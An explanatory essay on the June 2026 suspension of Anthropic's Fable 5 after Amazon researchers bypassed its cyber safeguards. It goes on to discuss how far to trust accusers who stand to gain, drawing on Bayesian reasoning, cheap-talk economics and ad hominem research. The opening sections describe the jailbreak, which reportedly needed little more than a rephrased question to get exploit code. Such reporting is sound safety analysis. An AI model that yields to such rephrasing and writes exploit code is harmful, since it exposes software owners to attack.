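Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organizations could use, but with strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber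 abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they competed with Anthropic.

On Friday 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company got 90 minutes' notice of a "national security threat" and no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day asking Anthropic to act. David Sacks, by then an informal adviser to the president, said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

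At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an order barring any foreign national, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because the government was using powers designed for other kinds of export.

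The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### How serious the flaw was

The jailbreak was real, but it probably did not make Fable 5 much more dangerous than other models already on sale. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

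Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but two outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said the information was "still a long way from dangerous", according to GeekWire.

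Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic was able to fix the problem within weeks, which gives some support to Sacks's complaint that it should have acted sooner. But a company that withdrew a model after every minor jailbreak could hardly sell one, since researchers can find some way around every current model's safeguards.

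Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos probably made the government's reaction stronger. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. Altman had charged that the warnings were marketing, but they also helped cost Anthropic more than two weeks of sales of its best models.

### What is known about Amazon's part

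| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic confirmed it | Very well |
| The government acted after learning of the jailbreak | Anthropic and Sacks both said so | Very well |
| Jassy spoke to Bessent about it | Unnamed sources in several news reports; Amazon did not confirm or deny it | Fairly well |
| Jassy also expressed concern about other companies' models | Two people familiar with Amazon | Weakly, since it makes Amazon look less hostile to Anthropic |
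| Amazon's report was the main reason for the order | Officials and reporters gave other reasons too | Not established |

The government may have been ready to act before Jassy called. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The Washington Post then reported that Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organizations due to get access, and had later disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials thought had ties to China. Anthropic cut off that company's access when the government asked, and it said officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the order.

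If that account is right, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to do something the National Security Agency already wanted. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns The Washington Post, and the story made Amazon look less responsible. There is no evidence that he influenced the story, and Albergotti had already reported in Semafor the suspicion about China.

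Amazon's interests were as mixed as Microsoft's. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon owed more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Amazon also sold Claude to its cloud customers, so it lost a product when Fable went offline. Some analysts suspected rivalry anyway, because Amazon builds its own models and sells those of Anthropic's competitors through the same cloud service.

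The rivalry explanation is weak. Amazon was likely to lose far more from damage to Anthropic than its own models could gain, especially while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Amazon also told Anthropic about the flaw before it told the government, which gave Anthropic a chance to fix it. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. Or he may have wanted to please an administration that regulates Amazon and buys from it, and a warning about a company the administration already disliked would have been an easy way to do that.

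Any competitor that hoped to profit from the order had little time to do so. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on the last, because the researchers had reportedly done little more than rephrase a question. The two companies could therefore have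 disagreed in good faith, with Amazon alarmed by how easy the jailbreak was and Anthropic unworried about what it could do.

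## How much to believe an accuser with something to gain

When Amazon researchers reported a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon had reasons both to help and to hurt Anthropic. Anthropic could check the report and confirmed the gap, so nobody had to work out Amazon's motives to know it was real. Most accusations between AI companies are harder to check, so an outsider has to decide how much to trust the accuser.

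### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

Logicians call an argument *ad hominem* ("against the person") when it attacks the speaker instead of the claim. In an old example from Lander University's *Introduction to Logic*, Democrats claimed that a protective American tariff would raise the cost of living, and an opponent answered by bringing up one of their past failings. Even if the failing was real, it had no bearing on how a tariff affects prices. Similarly, Nvidia's interest in fast AI development does not make Jensen Huang wrong about the danger.

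An accuser's motive matters when he is asking people to take his word. If a company publishes a jailbreak that works on a rival's model, anyone can try it, and the company's motive makes no difference to the result. But Dario Amodei gave no scores to support his 2025 claim about DeepSeek's safeguards, so it was fair to consider what he stood to gain.

Philosophers increasingly accept this distinction. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, argues that attacks on a speaker are often legitimate because facts about a speaker can be evidence for or against what he says. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional methods of judging arguments leave out the reliability of the source, while probability theory can include it.

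### Putting numbers on an accusation

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest when written in odds. A 20 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if what it says is true than if it is false. A motive affects the answer through this ratio. Someone who would make the accusation whether or not it was true has a ratio close to 1, and his accusation should hardly change anyone's mind.

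In an invented example, an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI model has a serious defect. There is a 90 percent chance that a rival company would accuse the developer if the defect existed, and a 60 percent chance if it did not. A disinterested expert would have a 50 percent chance of warning about a defect if it existed, and a 5 percent chance if it did not.

| What the outsider hears | Probability if there is a defect | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a defect afterwards |
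|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival accuses | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The expert warns | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| The rival says nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| The expert says nothing | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |

Among 100 such models, 20 would be defective. The rival would attack 18 of those and 48 of the 80 sound ones, so only 18 of its 66 accusations, or 27 percent, would be right. The expert would miss half the defective models but wrongly warn about only 4 sound ones, so 10 of the expert's 14 warnings, or 71 percent, would be right.

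The rival's silence is more informative than its accusation. This rival attacks at almost every opportunity, so if it does not criticize a model, it has probably looked for a fault and found none. It stays silent about 34 of the 100 models, and only 2 of those are defective. The expert's silence is weaker evidence that a model is sound, because the expert often misses defects or does not mention them.

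That reasoning fails if the rival has another reason to keep quiet. Suppose its own model has the same defect whenever the other company's does, so that it would accuse with probability 0.3 if the defect existed and still 0.6 if it did not. Silence is then 1.75 times as likely if the defect exists (0.7 divided by 0.4), so it raises the chance of a defect from 20 to about 30 percent. This could easily happen in AI, where rival models often fail in similar ways. A rival may also say nothing because it has never had access to the model, fears a lawsuit, or does business with the developer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic.

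An outsider who hears from several people can multiply their likelihood ratios only if each reached a conclusion separately. If the rival and the expert both warn about the model after doing their own tests, the odds of a defect become 0.25 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.75, or a 79 percent chance. If the rival is only repeating what the expert said, its statement adds no evidence. On social media it can be hard to tell which has happened, because fifty posts about a defect may all repeat one claim.

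A regulator can be right to investigate even a weak accusation that is probably false. Suppose testing the model costs $1 million and would certainly reveal the defect, while missing the defect would cost $4 million. The test is worth paying for if the chance of a defect is above 25 percent. The original 20 percent chance was too low to justify the test, but the rival's accusation raises it above 25 percent.

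### What economists have proved about interested speakers

The invented example takes the speakers' behaviour as given. Economists have also studied what a self-interested speaker chooses to say when he knows the listener understands his interests.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They proved that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's cannot credibly report the exact truth, and can at most reveal which of several ranges it lies in.

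Suppose the danger from a rival's AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and the public wants its caution to match the danger exactly. The accuser wants the public to be 10 points more cautious than that. If the public believed his exact figures, he would add 10 to each one. The public would learn to subtract 10, he would add more, and soon the public could learn nothing from his figures. But he can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. If he says "below", the public chooses a caution of 15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", it chooses 65. When the danger is exactly 30, he wants a caution of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so at any other level of danger he does better by telling the truth.

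The more the accuser's interests differ from the public's, the less he can communicate. If he wanted the public to be 25 or more points too cautious, nobody could learn anything from him. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything if he shares the listener's interests and nothing if he gains exactly what the listener loses.

These results assume that the listener knows how large the speaker's bias is and that lying never hurts the speaker. Neither assumption is quite true of AI leaders. The public can only guess how much a leader would gain from a given warning, and because leaders speak in public for years, they can lose credibility by lying. Still, the theory suggests that an executive's warning gives only rough information. Calling an AI dangerous may mean something, but the difference between "dangerous" and "extremely dangerous" probably means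 little.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to situations where speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify whatever they say. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the popular belief that competition between interested parties brings out the truth in the second situation.

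They found that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition between interested parties to learn the truth. Suppose every AI company has a score for how well its own model resists jailbreaks, and can keep the score secret but not falsify it. The company with the best score publishes it. The public can then infer that any silent company is not the best, so the second-best company publishes too, and so on down to the worst. A listener who assumes the worst about silence will therefore learn every company's score. By that reasoning, people should have thought badly of Grok 4's safeguards as soon as xAI released it without a system card.

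Less sophisticated listeners do not know which facts are missing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally solve this problem, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will want to publish whatever the other wants to hide.

Secrecy weakens this result in AI. A company can expose a rival's fault only if it knows about the fault and can prove it. Any competitor could download DeepSeek's models and test them, but OpenAI could not freely examine Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting access to it. Internal safety tests are even more secret, and if a company dislikes a result and says nothing, its rivals may not even know that the test took place. The companies' interests also sometimes align, because they all have a reason to keep quiet about a weakness that every frontier model shares.

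In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) used a cheap-talk model to study whether a decision maker does better by consulting two biased experts, one after the other, instead of one. The second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, a single round does not bring out the whole truth, though an extended debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

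So someone who has heard Anthropic criticize OpenAI might learn more from OpenAI's reply than from similar criticism by Elon Musk. But Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts already know the truth. Real companies run different tests and hire different people, so a second rival with its own evidence can add information even if it has the same motive. The model applies best to a second rival who offers only an opinion.

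### How people react to a speaker's motives

Experiments suggest that people can handle this kind of reasoning fairly well, at least in simple cases. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, ran three experiments on the argument that an idea must be bad because Hitler approved of it. Two used participants' own probability estimates to calculate how convincing the argument should be, and the third gave participants the relevant frequencies. Participants' ratings were close to the calculated values.

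*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (Bhatia and Oaksford, 2015) measured how much an attack on a speaker's character changed people's beliefs. People were extremely sensitive to whether the attack was relevant. Bhatia and Oaksford thought it very unlikely that jurors could suppress this sensitivity when a judge told them to ignore a witness's bad character.

But people may give a relevant motive too much weight. In the first experiment in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), 439 college students read 12 scientific claims on invented or unfamiliar subjects. Six of the claims came with a criticism of the research or the researcher, and students rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale.

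One claim was that an ingredient in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some students learned that the study had no control group, while others learned that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for more than eight years. Across all the claims, learning of a flaw in the research reduced support by 0.63 points (0.44 standard deviations), and learning of a conflict of interest reduced it by 0.59 points (0.41 standard deviations). Both effects are moderate, and they are too close to tell apart. Learning that colleagues considered the scientist sloppy reduced support by only 0.15 points.

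A study of cancer risk is nearly worthless without a control group, but a study by a consultant may be good. The students probably gave too much weight to the conflict of interest, although they knew so little about the subjects that they had few other clues. A company that wants to discredit a warning may do about as much damage by mentioning that the speaker owns shares as by finding a real fault in the evidence.

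Asking speakers to declare their interests looks like an easy remedy, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that it can make things worse. They asked 147 students to play a game with jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Others, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and then suggest a value. In one group the advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate. In the other two groups they earned more when the guesses were too high, and in one of these a notice in large type told the estimators so. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives these results:

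| Average | Advisers gained from accuracy | Advisers gained from high guesses, no notice | Advisers gained from high guesses, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the advisers suggested | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| How far they exaggerated their own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Value the estimators guessed | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimators' error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

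The notice made the advisers exaggerate more than twice as much. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators who saw the notice moved about $2.50 further from the advice on average, but the advice had risen by $4. Their errors grew by $1.55, or about 0.8 standard deviations, and they earned less money.

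Students in the coin experiment tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes improved their estimates, and distrusting it could make them worse. To avoid this problem, Cain and his co-authors ran a second study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. The advisers again exaggerated more when they had to declare their interest. On average, they suggested about $204,000 with no conflict of interest, $236,000 with an undeclared conflict and $255,000 with a declared one.

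Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of these experiments are unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the speaker is lying on purpose. Cain has an interest in defending his earlier result, but the objection is reasonable. Few AI executives set out to lie, and a listener who is looking for a liar may miss an honest person whose interests have distorted his judgement.

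When Boaz Barak criticized xAI in 2025, he mentioned that he worked for a competitor. The disclosure was useful to readers, but it did not make his criticism any more accurate, and they would have been wrong to trust him more because of it.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of AI leaders also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

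The catastrophe headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, that concern rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the headlines thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 people.

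This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people forget about present harms, but it is weaker evidence about politics, because a legislature has limited time. A committee that spends a year on extinction may not get to surveillance, even if its members worry about both. Sarah Shoker's complaint in September 2026 was partly about what people were discussing, which a survey of individual concern does not measure.

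### Whether the public believes the executives

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that, as of late 2025, messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization. They attributed this partly to people avoiding thoughts of death and finding exponential growth hard to grasp. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more. They work for campaign and policy organisations, which have a professional interest in knowing what messages work but may also prefer some conclusions to others.

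By September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. At least 47 percent must therefore have held both views, so many people apparently agree with the warning without trusting the executives who give it.

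Other polls that month had similar results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 69 percent of whom had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the poll, 55 percent thought slowing down was a good thing and 13 percent thought it was a bad thing, but 73 percent worried that the companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 Americans in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Politico found that majorities in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany agreed, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

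It is hard to say how much the executives contributed to this. People may have been reacting instead to the attack on Hugging Face or to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Some opinions had barely moved. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, which could be chance in a poll of that size.

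The public is reasonable to both fear AI and distrust the companies building it. Someone who distrusts the companies can still believe the danger is real, and can ask for a check that does not depend on the companies' word. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

### Short sellers

A short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Some short sellers then publish evidence that the company is a fraud. They profit if other investors believe them, so their motive to accuse is at least as strong as any AI executive's.

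Short sellers also lose money if their accusation doesn't convince people for long enough. Before fees, someone who borrows and sells 100 shares at $50 makes $2,000 if the price falls to $30 and loses $5,000 if it rises to $100. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit on how high a share price can go.

Many of short sellers' accusations have turned out to be right. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research, which had bet against the truck maker Nikola, reported that a promotional video showed a Nikola truck rolling down a hill. Nikola conceded that the truck had not been moving under its own power. In 2022 a jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud, though President Trump later pardoned him. The finance researchers Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied companies that American regulators had punished for misstating their accounts. They reported in 2010 that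 bets against those companies had been growing for 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, especially in the worst cases.

Karpoff and Lou's result shows that short sellers can detect fraud, but not what share of their public accusations are true. That share is hard to calculate because regulators never investigate many of the accused companies. Some accusers are unreliable. The law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 attacks on American companies, published under false names between 2010 and 2017. Share prices tended to fall after an attack and then recover sharply, as one would expect if the attacks were misleading. Authors who lost their credibility could start again under another name.

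A short seller can also be partly right and still lose. In 2012 the investor Bill Ackman bet $1 billion against Herbalife, which sells nutritional products through a network of distributors, and called it a pyramid scheme. The Federal Trade Commission later made Herbalife pay $200 million and change how it rewarded its distributors, but did not call it a pyramid scheme. The share price rose anyway, and Ackman ended the bet in 2018 with a heavy loss.

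Short sellers who use their own names can lose money and damage their reputations if they are wrong, so they have a reason to check their facts first. An AI leader who calls a rival's model dangerous has much less to lose. If the model turns out to be safe, he keeps his shares, and few people remember what he said. He could take on some of the short seller's risk by naming a test in advance and promising to withdraw the accusation if the model passed. Amodei's September 2026 forecast that AI agents might take over the internet came fairly close to this because it had a deadline. But he said only that it might happen, so the forecast can't be clearly wrong.

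### Signs of a stronger claim

These results suggest looking for several signs that the accuser would have been less likely to make the claim if it were false.

The most useful sign is that other people can check the claim. Suppose the rival in the earlier example gives the exact wording of a jailbreak that it says makes the model explain how to build a weapon. Anyone could expose a false claim within hours, so the rival might make it with probability 0.6 if the defect existed and only 0.03 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and the chance of a defect rises from 20 to 83 percent. An interested accuser with a checkable claim can therefore deserve more belief than the disinterested expert, whose warning raised the chance to 71 percent, and the accuser's motive hardly matters once somebody has tried the jailbreak.

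A claim is also stronger if it is a statement against interest, meaning that it harms the speaker's own position if people believe it. Anthropic's favourable report on OpenAI's o3 in 2025 is an example. But a sacrifice can also benefit the speaker. Anthropic's promise to keep advertisements out of Claude cost it little and earned it a lot of attention, so an outsider should weigh what the speaker lost against what he gained.

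A warning is more credible if the speaker held the same view before he could profit from it. Amodei, for example, was discussing superintelligent AI in 2013. But an old fear of AI in general is not evidence about a particular model that a competitor released years later. It can also be hard to tell when a speaker first had something to gain, as it was with Musk's private plans for OpenAI in 2017.

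It also matters whether the speaker's own company meets the standard he applies to others. If it does not, he may still be right, and rejecting his claim for that reason is the fallacy called *tu quoque* ("you too"). But a leader who tolerates the same fault in his own company probably does not consider it very serious. His accusation is also little help to a customer choosing between, say, ChatGPT and Grok, because a fault that both share does not show which is safer.

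Finally, people without a stake may agree with the accuser. Their agreement counts for much more if they have examined the evidence themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos. A journalist or politician who only repeats the company's description adds no evidence. Completely disinterested experts are rare, since even academics compete for grants and attention. Where none are available, a good substitute is someone who would lose if the accusation were believed. If a company's investor or supplier confirms a rival's complaint about it, that is better evidence than another rival's agreement.

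If an accuser's warning hurts their own interests, came early or fits a consistent record, that is mainly evidence that they are sincere. A test that other people can repeat is evidence about the AI itself, so an outsider with little time should look for one first and examine the accuser's history only if none exists.
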